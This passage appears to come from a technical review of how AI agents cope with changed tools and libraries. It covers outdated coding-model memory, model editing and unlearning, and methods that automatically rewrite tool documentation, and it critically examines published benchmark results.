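*Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) describes a gateway that sits between a company's agents and its MCP servers and automatically replaces old copies of tool definitions. A scheduled job looks for recently modified servers, deletes the stored tool definitions, fetches new ones and rebuilds the search index.

Other methods rewrite the documentation itself. In an early form of this, ToolEVO had the model write a description of a new API after calling it successfully and add the description to its prompt. Without that step, the trained Llama-3-8B scored 55.4% instead of 61.6% on the easier questions with the second set of API changes. But most of the model's ability to adapt came from learning to interpret errors. When the researchers removed its reflection on incorrect calls, the score fell to 41.7%.

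More recent methods keep revising tool descriptions while the agent is in use. In *Beyond Static Toolsets* (2026), Wu, Meij and Yilmaz have agents do this as tools appear, change or go out of use. STEWARD, the method introduced with *Δτ-Bench*, stores tools together with knowledge of how to use them, so that the agent keeps useful experience when the toolset changes. Any such method needs a way to identify which experience still applies, because rewriting descriptions in batches may mix results from before and after a change.

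When a call fails with an error, these methods can use the error to identify what no longer works. Silent changes produce no error, so finding them takes deliberate tests, and ordinary requests are poor tests. In *Accepted but Wrong*, Chen and colleagues examined repairs to small programs after documented changes to Python, Node.js and SQLite. Checks with typical inputs let through 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one unusual input, chosen by reading the release note, cut this to 6.5%. A procedure that revises tool descriptions would probably also benefit from using the changelog to decide which calls to test.

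Hosted services can change without a changelog entry. To detect this, a developer can save a set of requests and responses and repeat the requests at intervals, as *ProbeID* did. If a response differs, someone still has to work out whether the tool's behavior has changed or only the data it returns, such as the current weather.

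## Stale memory: coding models given current documentation for changed libraries

A model can have current documentation in its prompt and still follow an outdated version it learned in training. Researchers have studied this mostly with coding models, which learn popular libraries from public code, much of it written for older versions. An agent that calls a well-known public API can have the same problem.

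### One deprecated function

The developers of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, have deprecated `torch.svd()`, a function that splits a matrix into three simpler ones. It still works but will disappear from a later release, and they recommend `torch.linalg.svd()` instead. In *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave a small coding model the opening lines of a function named `svd_basis`, and the model completed it with `torch.svd()`.

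Now suppose the prompt also contains PyTorch's notice about the change. In the notation of the first section, the documentation *D* is correct, but training on old code has shaped *p*, the function that turns the prompt into probabilities. The notice makes the new name more likely, but the training still favours the old one, which followed similar lines of code in the training data. Researchers call this a context-memory conflict.

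Using the new function's name doesn't fully solve the problem, because the old function returns a matrix *V* and the new one returns the transpose of *V*. A model that changes the name but otherwise writes the code it remembers will transpose the matrix a second time. If the matrix is square, the program runs without an error but computes the wrong result.

Coding models often write outdated calls when they aren't told that a library has changed. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study, *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2025), in which 25 to 38% of the calls that models wrote for eight Python libraries were deprecated. The 2026 paper measures how much current documentation corrects this.

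### 270 changes and 11 models

Ashik and colleagues took 270 changes from the release notes of Python libraries such as NumPy, pandas and SciPy, with 118 coming from SciPy. All the changes were released after December 2023, and they chose 11 models whose training data ended before then. Each model had to write a short program demonstrating the changed function. In one condition it saw only a brief notice of the change, for example that SciPy had removed `scipy.histogram` and that `numpy.histogram` replaces it. In the other it also saw the function's full documentation.

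The researchers scored the programs in two stages. If a model writes *N* programs, *A* of them use at least part of the change, and *R* of those *A* run without an error in the right version of the library, then

adoption rate = *A* / *N*  and  executable rate = *R* / *A*.

GPT-5 mini judged whether a program had adopted the change, and it agreed with human judges on 91.4% of a sample of 1,000. On average, full documentation raised the adoption rate from 74.64% to 92.87%. The next table gives executable rates in per cent, averaged over the 11 models. For the last column, the researchers also told the models to reason before writing the program and to check it against the documentation afterwards.

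| Kind of change | Changes | Notice only | With documentation | With reasoning and self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated function with a replacement | 45 | 45.7 | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Modified function | 128 | 44.4 | 58.2 | 67.9 |
| New function | 97 | 37.5 | 63.7 | 74.8 |
| Average of the three | | 42.55 | 66.36 | 73.9 |

The executable rate leaves out programs that ignored the change. If we count those as failures, about 34% of all programs succeeded with the notice alone, 58% with documentation, and 67% with the extra instructions.

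Modified functions are the best test of the conflict between a model's memory and current documentation. A new function has no old version to remember, and many of the replacements for deprecated functions were already in the libraries before the models' training ended. When a function keeps its name but changes a parameter, the model has to override a version it learned well in training, and documentation helped least in these cases.

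Ashik and colleagues report that reasoning and self-checking improved the executable rate by 11.33%. This is a relative gain, equal to about 7.5 percentage points, of which self-checking accounts for about 6. A few models produced most of the gain. On modified functions, nearly half of it came from CodeLlama-13B, and on new functions almost nine tenths came from the four DeepSeek-R1 models. During the self-check, the models could reread their programs but not run them.

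Two models' programs that used a modified function were less likely to run when the models were given documentation. For GPT-4o mini, the share that ran fell from 77.7% to 70.2%, which could be chance, but for CodeLlama-13B it fell from 41.9% to 14.3%. With the extra instructions and the same documentation, CodeLlama-13B reached 64.2%, so the documentation can't have been too difficult for it to use.

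### How the programs failed

Even with the extra instructions, 976 of the 2,970 programs failed. GPT-5 mini sorted them by cause.

Of these, 195 did not adopt the change at all. The model ignored the notice in 42.1% of them, used only the old function in 16.4%, and mixed old and new in 12.3%. The rest mostly contained functions that don't exist or code unrelated to the change. In one example, GPT-4o mini was told to use NumPy's new function `unique_values`, but it called the older `unique` and used the new name for a variable.

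The other 781 programs adopted the change but crashed. Wrong parameters caused 26.6% of the crashes, and false assumptions about the function's behaviour caused 16%. A further 47.9% were unrelated to the change and were mostly syntax errors. One model passed SciPy the option `genz-malek`, which Ashik and colleagues classify as an invention, although it differs by one letter from SciPy's real option `genz-malik`.

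Ashik and colleagues blame the failures on models falling back on memorised patterns. Their counts only partly support this. Programs that visibly used the old function, alone or mixed with the new one, make up about 6% of failures. Memory may also explain many of the ignored notices and wrong parameters, but a weak model makes such mistakes with unfamiliar functions too. The experiment included no unchanged functions for comparison.

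*LibEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark covering 29 library versions, compares models' scores on changed and unchanged functions from the same releases. Scores on changed functions fell by 4.8 points as release dates approached the end of a model's training data, and by a further 8.3 points after it. Scores on unchanged functions stayed flat, so the changes themselves must be responsible for the decline. The decline begins before the training data ends, probably because the data contains far more code for old versions than for the latest one.

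### Newer models

Ashik and colleagues tested mostly small open models, and the only proprietary one was GPT-4o mini. Models of late 2026 are much better at coding. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, had reached 97% by September 2026.

That score doesn't measure how well the same models handle changed libraries. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) has 328 problems, each built around a breaking change in a Python library and checked with unit tests. For models tested in 2025, scores on it correlated only moderately with SWE-bench scores (*r* = 0.675) and hardly at all with scores on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles (*r* = 0.130). The best of these models solved about half the GitChameleon problems.

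More recent evidence comes from companies that want coding agents to use their products correctly. Google had replaced the library that developers use to call its Gemini models, but Gemini kept writing code for the old one. *Closing the knowledge gap with agent skills* (Schmid and McDonald, 2026) describes the remedy, a "skill", a short file of instructions that an agent loads when a task seems to call for it. This skill lists the current models and libraries, gives a minimal code sample for each library, and links to documentation the agent can fetch. Schmid and McDonald tried it on 117 requests and counted a request as failed if the code used an old library.

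The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap* gives the exact result for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table's other figures come from a mid-2026 talk by McDonald, which Conffab published as *Building SDKs in the Agentic Era*.

| Model | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.2% | 96.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | over 70% | 90% |

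These are large gains, but the measure resembles the adoption rate, on which even the older models averaged 93% with documentation. The test shows that newer models switch libraries when they have the right text, but not whether their code ran. Gemini 3.5 Flash started higher partly because its training data was more recent and partly because Google had begun fine-tuning its models on the new library. As McDonald pointed out, that doesn't help other library maintainers.

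An early version of the skill also gave agents links to Google's complete API specification, in two files of more than 80,000 tokens each. When the team removed those links, every model did as well or better except Gemini 3 Flash, which dropped by just under 2%. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose to the 70% in the table. The team had good reason to add the links, since the specification is the definitive source, and discovered the harm only when it reran the test.

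### Getting the model to look

Documentation that an agent must fetch helps only if the agent fetches it. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* compares two ways of supplying documentation for version 16 of Next.js, the company's web framework. With a compressed 8 KB index of the documentation in a file that the agent always reads, the pass rate was 100%. With a skill, which the agent has to choose to load, the pass rate was at most 79%, and only when the instructions explicitly told the agent to use the skill. Without those instructions, the pass rate was no higher than with no documentation.

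According to The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents*, the agents ignored the skill in more than half the cases. Stale memory may be part of the reason, since a model with a detailed memory of an older Next.js version can write plausible code without looking anything up.

Next.js now includes its documentation in the installed package, so the text always matches the version in the project. Its development tool also adds a notice for agents, headed "This is NOT the Next.js you know", which warns that functions may differ from the training data and tells the agent to read the relevant guide first. Google recommends similar project rules for Gemini, which require the agent to consult the documentation before writing any Gemini code and forbid the old libraries by name. These warnings are needed because of what the model learned in training, so they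 would be of little use to a person reading the manual for the first time, and their value can change with each new model.

For its other products, Google runs a documentation service, which Kuras (2026) announced in February in *Introducing the Developer Knowledge API and MCP Server*. An agent can use the service to search Google's documentation and receive short passages. According to Google's *Connect to the Developer Knowledge MCP server*, the agent can then request the whole page if a passage isn't enough, which avoids filling the prompt with text the agent may not need.

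A live service also avoids a weakness of skills, which users install as copies that can go out of date. McDonald warned that users get no notice when an installed skill is a year old. An agent with such a copy would have stale documentation that might match its stale memory.

### Repairs that run and give wrong results

Ashik and colleagues' executable rate would count the program in the first example as a success even with the wrong matrix. In *Accepted but Wrong*, the source of the previous section's figures on test inputs, Chen and colleagues study this kind of error. They gave models a working program and excerpts from official release notes, and asked them to make the program work on a newer version of Python, Node.js or SQLite. One of the version changes makes a program print `3` where it used to print `Priority.HIGH`. The program still runs, but whatever reads its output next may no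 longer interpret it correctly.

The models built their repairs by choosing from prepared pieces of code. Each model made 456 attempts in each condition, and the table shows how many wrong repairs got through.

| Model | No check | Check with typical inputs | Check with one unusual input added |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 45 | 22 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 182 | 98 | 24 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 111 | 71 | 8 |
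| Qwen3.6-35B | 97 | 49 | 7 |

The model's prompt included the unusual input, which was again written from the release note, so some of the improvement may come from better repairs rather than a stricter check. For GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, the numbers were too small for a firm conclusion.

Chen and colleagues also had three of the models write whole programs. Among wrong programs that ran cleanly, the unusual input cut the share that passed from 51.7% to 11.4% for gpt-oss-20b and from 65.3% to 11.3% for Qwen3.6. GPT-5.6-luna made few mistakes, but they were much harder to catch, and its share fell only from 71.3% to 48.1%.

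A model can write the test inputs too. GPT-5.6-luna wrote up to three per task after seeing the release note and the program's requirements, but not the program. Checks with these inputs let through 7.0% of all possible wrong repairs, close to the 6.5% for the researchers' own input. The model also had to mark the inputs for which the old output was still required. When the researchers kept only those, the share rose to 15.7%, because the model, even with the release note in its prompt, had wrongly excluded many of the inputs that revealed the change. A developer could therefore let a model propose tests for a changed tool, but shouldn't let it discard any based on its judgement of whether the old output is still required.

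### Changing the model instead of the prompt

The other way to resolve the conflict is to change the knowledge stored in the model, and researchers have looked for methods that require fewer resources than retraining.

Lin and colleagues tested ten model-editing methods on three coding models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. These methods replace one piece of a model's knowledge by adjusting some of its weights or adding a small memory to it. The best existing method, AdaLoRA, taught the models the new functions but also interfered with their use of unrelated ones. The researchers' variant, AdaLoRA-L, identifies the layers that matter for all functions and leaves them unchanged. An edit took 3.8 seconds on average, after a one-time analysis of one to three minutes, and needed about 12 GB of graphics memory.

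They compared it with REPLACEAPI, a method from *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* that leaves the weights unchanged. It looks for deprecated names in the model's output, cuts the output off at the old name, inserts the new one and has the model continue from there. The user has to wait for the whole completion, and each correction costs a second call to the model. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Coder, in per cent:

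| What the model wrote | AdaLoRA-L | REPLACEAPI |
|---|---|---|
| New function, in the code used for the edit | 98.2 | 97.8 |
| Whole line as in the original program, same code | 63.9 | 22.8 |
| New function, in different code | 74.3 | 97.2 |
| Whole line as in the original program, different code | 21.4 | 22.8 |

Lin and colleagues argue that editing gives the model knowledge of the new function, including its parameters, whereas REPLACEAPI only swaps names. The second row supports this, but there the model is completing the same line that the edit trained it on. The advantage disappears in different code, which suggests that the edit taught the model that line more than it taught the function. For the other two models, REPLACEAPI reproduced the whole line more often than AdaLoRA-L did.

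Editing also worked badly for many functions at once. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, applied AdaLoRA-L to dozens of deprecated functions and compared it with eight methods of unlearning. Unlearning makes the old function less likely without prescribing what the model should write instead. The best method, Gradient Difference, trains the model to minimise

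*L*(keep) − *L*(forget),

where *L* is the usual training loss, which is high when the model finds a text improbable. The "forget" texts contain the deprecated function, and the "keep" texts are other completions that the model itself had written for the same prompts. For Qwen2.5-Coder, the results in per cent were:

| Measure | Original model | Gradient Difference | AdaLoRA-L |
|---|---|---|---|
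| Completions with the old function | 33.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 |
| Completions with its replacement | 19.6 | 35.3 | 88.0 |
| Unrelated function calls left unchanged | – | 95.2 | 43.0 |
| HumanEval (general programming tasks) | 51.8 | 51.2 | 4.3 |

AdaLoRA-L switched the models to the new functions but badly damaged almost everything else they could do, and the three models lost an average of 89.57% of their HumanEval scores. Gradient Difference did little damage and needed moderate training time and fairly little memory, but it can't teach a model a function it doesn't already know. With StarCoder2, another of the three models, it cut the old functions from 28.3% of completions to 3.8%, while the replacements rose only from 13.6% to 15.0%. In place of the old functions, the model mostly wrote other code, which may or may not have been correct. Functions deprecated after a model's training data ended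 were also much harder to remove, and developers would most need the method for those functions.

All these methods change the model's weights, which users of the leading proprietary models can't access. The changes also affect everyone who uses the edited model, whereas documentation in the prompt can vary by project. A developer can provide the old manual for a project that still runs on an old release of PyTorch and may need `torch.svd()`, and the new manual for another project. For most developers, putting documentation in the prompt is more practical, even though the model sometimes ignores it.

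Training can also teach a model to rely on the text it receives. In *Gorilla* (2023), an early example, Patil, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to write calls to public collections of machine-learning models, and included retrieved documentation in some of its training prompts. When they edited a documentation entry after training to name a different version of an image model, Gorilla's calls changed to match. But retrieval sometimes made its answers worse, because the search returned the wrong page. ToolEVO, described in the previous section, instead trained a model to stop relying on the text when errors contradicted it.

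## Learning better documentation from the results of tool calls

Fine-tuning, model editing and unlearning all change the model and leave the tool's documentation unchanged. Another group of methods keeps the model fixed and uses a program to rewrite the documentation, based on evidence of how agents perform with it.

Let *θ* stand for the model's weights, *q* for a task, and *r* for the score the agent earns on that task, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training looks for the weights that give the highest average score with a given text *D*:

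*θ*′ = arg max E[*r*(*q*; *θ*, *D*)], over all *θ*.

Learned documentation comes from the same formula with the roles of *θ* and *D* exchanged, plus one condition:

*D*′ = arg max E[*r*(*q*; *θ*, *D*)], over all *D* that are true of the tool.

E is the average over the tasks that agents are likely to meet. *PLAY2PROMPT* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), *JTPRO* (Ghoshal, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) and *AT-AT* (Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) all state an objective much like the second one, but without requiring the text to be true.

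### Reasons to change the text

The simplest reason to improve documentation instead of the model is lack of access to the model. Qu, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Exploration to Mastery* that fine-tuning needs open weights and a lot of computing power. A tool provider usually can't change the many agents that call its tools, but any improvement to a tool reaches all of them. Ravichandran and colleagues, who work at Netflix, start from this position.

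A developer can also read a changed sentence and correct it or restore the old one, whereas a change to the model's weights is unreadable.

Some facts also come to light only when somebody calls the tool, as with the share-price tool that needed different start and end dates.

The approach has an obvious limit too, since no description can make a broken tool work.

### Why the text has to be true as well as useful

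A false statement in the documentation lowers the score only if it makes the agent fail a test task, and it raises the score if it happens to help the agent pass. Suppose agents keep mistakenly using the weather tool for forecasts, and an optimiser adds the sentence "Works only for places in Norway." If most of the forecast requests in the test are about other countries, the agent stops making that mistake on them and its score goes up. But when a user asks for the current temperature in Lisbon, the agent will wrongly reply that it can't look it up.

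A separate check on the text would catch this. It could compare each new statement with the code, or make calls designed to prove the statement wrong. But it would not fix a flawed scoring method. In the phone-line example from tau2-bench, deleting the sentence that required an active line might raise the score, and a comparison with the code would not flag the deletion, because the text would then agree with the code.

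Of the methods below, one instructs its editor to keep the text consistent with the tool's results, and another always works from the original description to limit drift, but none tests the finished text statement by statement.

### DRAFT: one trial call per revision

Qu and colleagues designed DRAFT for a developer who has the old documentation and can call the tool, but has no solved tasks to learn from. A language model plays three roles in each round:

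1. As explorer, it invents a user request and suitable arguments, then calls the tool. If the request is too close in meaning to an earlier one (a cosine similarity above 0.9, where 1 means the same), the explorer discards it and writes another.
2. As analyser, it compares the result with the current documentation and suggests changes.
3. As rewriter, it produces the new text and proposes what to try next.

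The process ends after five rounds, or sooner if the text has nearly stopped changing. To measure this, DRAFT averages two kinds of similarity between the latest version *D*ᵢ and the one before it:

Δ = [sim(*D*ᵢ, *D*ᵢ₋₁) + BLEU(*D*ᵢ, *D*ᵢ₋₁)] / 2.

The first term compares meaning, and BLEU counts shared word sequences. DRAFT stops when Δ exceeds 0.75. In one case, the explorer's first call used an invalid ID, so the rewriter documented the error and suggested looking for a valid ID. The explorer found one in the third round, and the rewriter could then describe a successful result.

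A description that has stopped changing may still be wrong. Each round includes a single call, so the final description is based on five calls at most.

Qu and colleagues had GPT-4o revise the documentation and tested the revised version on requests about films (TMDB), music (Spotify) and a difficult part of ToolBench. The table shows the percentage of requests for which the agent's calls included the right tools in the right order. In the middle column, the agent had the original documentation but could backtrack and try other sequences of calls.

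| Model | Test | Original text | Original text, with backtracking | DRAFT's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | TMDB | 71.00 | 74.00 | 88.00 |
| GPT-4o | Spotify | 28.07 | 64.91 | 70.17 |
| GPT-4o | ToolBench | 37.00 | 41.00 | 51.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | TMDB | 48.00 | 50.00 | 62.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Spotify | 24.56 | 35.08 | 43.85 |
| GPT-4o-mini | ToolBench | 35.00 | 37.00 | 47.00 |
| Llama-3-70B | TMDB | 72.00 | 74.00 | 86.00 |
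| Llama-3-70B | Spotify | 26.31 | 63.15 | 66.66 |
| Llama-3-70B | ToolBench | 41.00 | 42.00 | 53.00 |

The gain on Spotify is much smaller when compared with backtracking. The percentages are consistent with a test of 57 requests, of which GPT-4o got 37 right with backtracking and 40 with DRAFT's text. The gains on the other two tests are more convincing. The measure doesn't cover the tool arguments or the final answer, so the results show that agents chose tools better but not that they completed more tasks.

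More revision did not always help. When the researchers removed the stopping rule and ran all five rounds, GPT-4o's score on TMDB fell from 88% to 80%, and they found the later versions of the documentation had grown long and repetitive. Without the similarity check on new requests, the score fell to 84%.

Three doctoral students also compared old and new documentation in 50 cases. They judged DRAFT's text more accurate for 56% of the ToolBench tools and 30% of the others, and never less accurate. Of these studies, this comparison comes closest to checking directly whether the documentation is accurate. The result is encouraging, but a text can be more accurate than a bad original and still contain errors.

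### Play2Prompt: keeping the version that scores best

DRAFT adopts each new version of the documentation without testing whether it helps an agent. Play2Prompt tests new versions first, using solved tasks that it creates itself because, like DRAFT, it starts with none.

Play2Prompt creates examples of tool use by starting with the call. A model tries calls until one works, looks at the result, and then writes a request that the call would answer. With a weather tool, it might call `get_weather(location="Oslo", units="celsius")`, receive 4, and write "How warm is it in Oslo?" with the answer "4 degrees". Play2Prompt prefers clear examples that the agent gets wrong with the original documentation, because easy ones would not reveal what the documentation lacks.

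These examples then serve as a test for the documentation. An editor model sees the agent's errors and writes several revisions of each current version. Each revision gets the score

*R*(*D*) = average performance on the examples when the agent has text *D*,

and the best ones go on to the next round. At the end, the agent receives the winning description together with some of the examples.

Fang and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, as the editor. They tested its edits on 310 requests from the Berkeley leaderboard and 790 from StableToolBench, a version of ToolBench that simulates unavailable APIs. The table shows the effects of the descriptions and the examples separately, as average scores in per cent.

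| Model | Test | Original | New descriptions | New examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Berkeley | 85.9 | 89.9 | 90.8 | 92.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | StableToolBench | 55.8 | 57.9 | 59.5 | 62.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Berkeley | 90.8 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 94.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | StableToolBench | 63.1 | 64.4 | 67.8 | 69.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | Berkeley | 87.0 | 89.0 | 91.9 | 92.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | StableToolBench | 60.7 | 63.5 | 65.3 | 65.9 |

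New descriptions alone added 1.3 to 4.0 points. The examples added more in five of the six rows, so a developer who adopts only the new descriptions should expect less than the full gain.

Play2Prompt can also repair missing and stale documentation. When the researchers deleted half the parameter descriptions in the Berkeley test, GPT-3.5's average fell from 87.0% to 77.8%, and Play2Prompt raised it to 87.3%. In another case, the documentation listed `start_date` and `end_date` as required parameters, but they had since been renamed `from` and `to` and made optional. The search first produced muddled text, then versions that solved requests without the dates, and finally the correct names.

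Play2Prompt has more trouble with silent failures, because it takes its "correct" answers from the tool's own output. If the tool returns wind chill as the temperature, the examples will treat wind chill as correct. Fang and colleagues also mention that Play2Prompt tests each tool on its own, and that it struggles with tools that need a long ID or an access token from another tool.

### ToolObserver: learning from whole tasks

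Some behaviour shows only in the course of a longer task. One call to a search engine reveals little about which questions it handles well. Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OPAQUETOOLSBENCH*, therefore built a benchmark of poorly described tools in three environments:

- **Function calls.** The researchers took 150 Berkeley tasks, replaced the functions' names with labels such as `function_1`, and removed most of the documentation.
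- **Chess.** The agent doesn't choose moves itself. At each turn it picks one of several undescribed chess programs, which then moves for it.
- **Search.** The agent answers hard research questions with search tools that each cover a different part of a fixed collection of documents.

The ToolObserver method has two modes. It learns in advance for chess and search, where many tasks use the same tools. The agent attempts all the training tasks with the current tool descriptions. An editor model then reads the traces in batches of ten, along with the correct answers or a score, and drafts new descriptions for each batch. A second pass merges the drafts and keeps only what several batches support. This cycle runs three times.

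For the function calls, every task has its own unfamiliar tools and there is nothing to train on. The agent attempts the task, the editor revises the documentation from the tool's results without seeing the correct answer, and the agent tries again, up to ten times. The agent therefore practises on the same request that the researchers then score. Repeated attempts would also be risky with a tool that sends payments.

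On the function calls, when the agents started with only the anonymous names, GPT-5 completed 80% of the tasks after ToolObserver's revisions and 44% after Play2Prompt's. Play2Prompt also used about 7.5 times as many tokens for exploration. When the agents had the real descriptions but no information about parameters, they at first scored zero because they kept calling the tools without arguments. ToolObserver raised GPT-5's score to 86%, compared with 95% with the real documentation.

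Hallinan and colleagues also measured how similar in meaning the learned text was to the real documentation. With anonymous names only, the text learned with GPT-5 scored 0.44, lower than Play2Prompt's 0.51, but agents did far better with it. Similarity is only a rough measure of accuracy.

The chess results show this much more clearly. One set of four programs played strongly in a single phase of the game and at random otherwise. Another set of three played at different strengths throughout. The results for GPT-5 were as follows (Elo is the standard chess rating, and higher is better).

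| Text in the prompt | Phase set: best program chosen | Phase set: Elo | Strength set: best program chosen | Strength set: Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23.5% | 728 | 24.9% | 1572 |
| Learned by ToolObserver | 40.1% | 1020 | 29.1% | 1756 |
| True description | 64.4% | 1411 | 100% | 2341 |

ToolObserver improved all four figures, but some of what it learned is false. The opening program plays well only while at least 26 pieces besides the kings remain on the board. The learned description recommends it as "a consolidation tool when already worse or in simplified positions, especially endgames", but in simplified positions it moves at random. The score probably rose because the descriptions of the other three programs became more accurate. A few trial calls in endgame positions would have exposed the error.

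For the strength set, an agent needed to know only that one program is stronger than the others. ToolObserver instead described each program as having its own style of play. It recommended the weakest for spotting immediate tactical chances and the strongest for solid defence, so an agent that followed the text would use the weakest program in the most tactical positions. The editor seems more likely to have found patterns in noise than real differences in style, since each training trace covered only ten moves, although Hallinan and colleagues read the descriptions as evidence that the method picks up nuances. GPT-5 chose the best of the three programs in 29.1% of cases, less often than random choice would have.

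Results on search were mixed. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 18.1% to 21.9%, close to the 22.5% it reached with true descriptions. When the agent also had a tool that searched everything, accuracy rose only from 21.8% to 22.1%, about two more correct answers out of 747 questions. With true descriptions, it reached 27.8%.

The results also depended on which model edited the text. GPT-5-mini completed 62% of one set of function-calling tasks when GPT-5 did the editing, 54% when GPT-5-mini did its own, and 48% when the older o3 did it.

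### DocsChisel: learning from failures with known answers

Lu and colleagues make more use of correct answers. Their field study suggested that different kinds of information help different agents, so their optimiser, DocsChisel, tailors the documentation to one target agent. It decides what information to add or remove and how to word the documentation.

DocsChisel starts from requests whose correct tool calls and outcomes are known. It sorts the tools by area of work, such as email or calendars, and divides each tool's requests into an optimisation set and a smaller validation set. The agent attempts both with the original text. DocsChisel then works on one tool at a time, repeating four steps:

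1. **Diagnose.** For every failed trace in the optimisation set, a model compares what the agent did with the correct answer and names the parts of the documentation that may be to blame.
2. **Plan.** The model turns each diagnosis into an instruction to add, remove or refine a particular kind of information. It then merges duplicates and settles conflicts.
3. **Rewrite.** The model applies the plan to the original text, not to the latest version, so that errors don't build up from one rewrite to the next.
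4. **Test.** The agent attempts both sets again with the new text. The version becomes a candidate only if success on the validation set is at least as high as it was with the original.

Suppose an email tool expects dates as `2026-03-05` and the agent sends "5 March". DocsChisel would diagnose the parameter's description as the cause, plan to refine it, and rewrite it to state the format. After five rounds, DocsChisel picks the candidate with the best validation score, or the shortest one if several are tied.

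It also keeps notes on which failures occurred, which changes helped, and which broke requests that had worked before. It reuses these notes for other tools in the same area, so notes from one calendar tool can guide its work on another.

The acceptance test is a good safeguard against harmful rewrites, but it is coarse here because the validation set had only 207 requests for 74 tools. Some requests count for several tools, but many tools must have had only a handful, so one lucky run can decide whether a version passes. DocsChisel also starts from the original text, and nothing prompts it to remove a false statement that never causes a failure in the optimisation set.

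### Relative gains and percentage points

Lu and colleagues report that DocsChisel improved task success by 95.89% on average over the original documentation. This is a relative gain:

relative gain = (after − before) / before.

A relative gain of 96% means that the success rate nearly doubled, not that it rose by 96 percentage points. For example, a rise from 10% to 19.6% and a rise from 40% to 78.4% are both relative gains of 96%, although the first is 9.6 percentage points and the second is 38.4.

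Averages of relative gains can also mislead because a low starting point inflates them. If success rises from 5% to 20% in one area and from 60% to 66% in another, the relative gains are 300% and 10%, which average 155%, while the average gain in percentage points is 10.5. DocsChisel's figures are sensitive in the same way. Its average relative gain for the nine areas of work alone was 194.22%, and the largest gains came in areas where the original success rate was low.

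In data analysis, an agent built on GPT-4o completed 56.25% of the test requests with DocsChisel's text. The notes reportedly improved this result by 76.47%, which implies a success rate of about 31.9% without them, 24 points lower. By the same calculation, success without the notes rose only from 30.0% after one round to 31.9% after five, so most of the benefit of repeated rounds came from the accumulated notes.

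The choice of editing model made as large a difference. The same agent completed 56.25% of tasks with documentation edited by Claude Haiku 4.5, 35.63% with GLM-5's edits, and 21.25% with GPT-4o's.

The evidence for an improvement is otherwise solid. The researchers held out 829 requests for the final test, ran the whole optimisation three times and tested each result five times. The gains remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

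| Method | Length of text (tokens) | Tokens to produce it | Minutes per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original documentation | 153 | – | – |
| EasyTool | 83 | 238 | 0.23 |
| DRAFT | 190 | 4,784 | 2.26 |
| DocsChisel | 189 | 4,481 | 12.65 |

EasyTool shortens documentation without running the tool. Processing the 74 tools one after another, at 12.65 minutes each, would take nearly 16 hours. The token count for DocsChisel probably covers only the editing, because each tool had at least 14 optimisation requests on average, and repeating those five times with a 189-token description would use more than 13,000 tokens.

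DocsChisel also beat DRAFT and EasyTool, with a relative gain of 46.11% over whichever did better in each setting. But it learned from 1,243 requests with known answers, about 17 per tool, which the other two lacked. DRAFT had only its own trial calls. The comparison shows that this extra evidence helps, but it is a weaker test of which procedure makes better use of the same evidence. (A later section describes an independent comparison.) The developer of a new tool would have to write the requests and answers.

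### Using records that already exist

JTPRO, a method from Ghoshal and colleagues at Oracle, also needs labelled requests, but it can work without running the tool. It compares the agent's call with the correct one, which suits companies that can't let an optimiser make calls to live systems. The loss is the sum of penalties for choosing the wrong tool, for missing or wrong arguments, and for any call that is not entirely right. JTPRO keeps a revision only if it scores better on a small batch of training requests and then at least matches the best score so far on a validation set.

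In one example, the agent confused `get_all_countries` with `get_countries_list`. JTPRO added a sentence to each description, reserving the second tool for questions about investing. It also edits the agent's general instructions and moves rules that many tools share, such as date formats, into them. Revising the descriptions and general instructions together worked better than revising either alone, but a tool provider can edit only the descriptions.

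AT-AT, the Netflix method, uses only existing traces. A coding agent reads them with their scores, looks for recurring failures, and edits the tools in a single pass. Because it can also read the tools' code, it can judge whether to fix a failure by improving a tool's documentation or the tool itself. For example, if a phone company's tool returns how much data a customer has used and the plan's limit, AT-AT can change it to return the remaining data as well.

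Ravichandran and colleagues tested it on a manually corrected edition of tau2-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the agent and 30 trials per task. Task success rose by 7.25 points in the telecom domain, the only statistically significant improvement. It rose by about 7 points in the airline domain, but that could be chance. In retail, every method they tried scored below the original tools.

When the researchers allowed AT-AT to edit only the descriptions, it did substantially worse in telecom and airline. Agents evidently also need better tool results and error messages, which no description can supply. A version of DRAFT significantly lowered success in telecom. The researchers had cut it down to one pass over old traces, without its trial calls, so the result is weak evidence about DRAFT itself. It does show that a plausible rewrite can do harm and should be tested before release.

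Editing the text alone helped in practice. AT-AT used logs of real use to revise descriptions on three of Netflix's own MCP servers. Agents then passed more unseen tasks on one server. On the other two, they did no worse and made fewer errors at lower cost.

### Whether learned text fits only one agent

If an optimiser tunes a description to one model, the description might be useless to another. This would matter most to providers, who serve many agents, and to anyone who expects to change models within a year.

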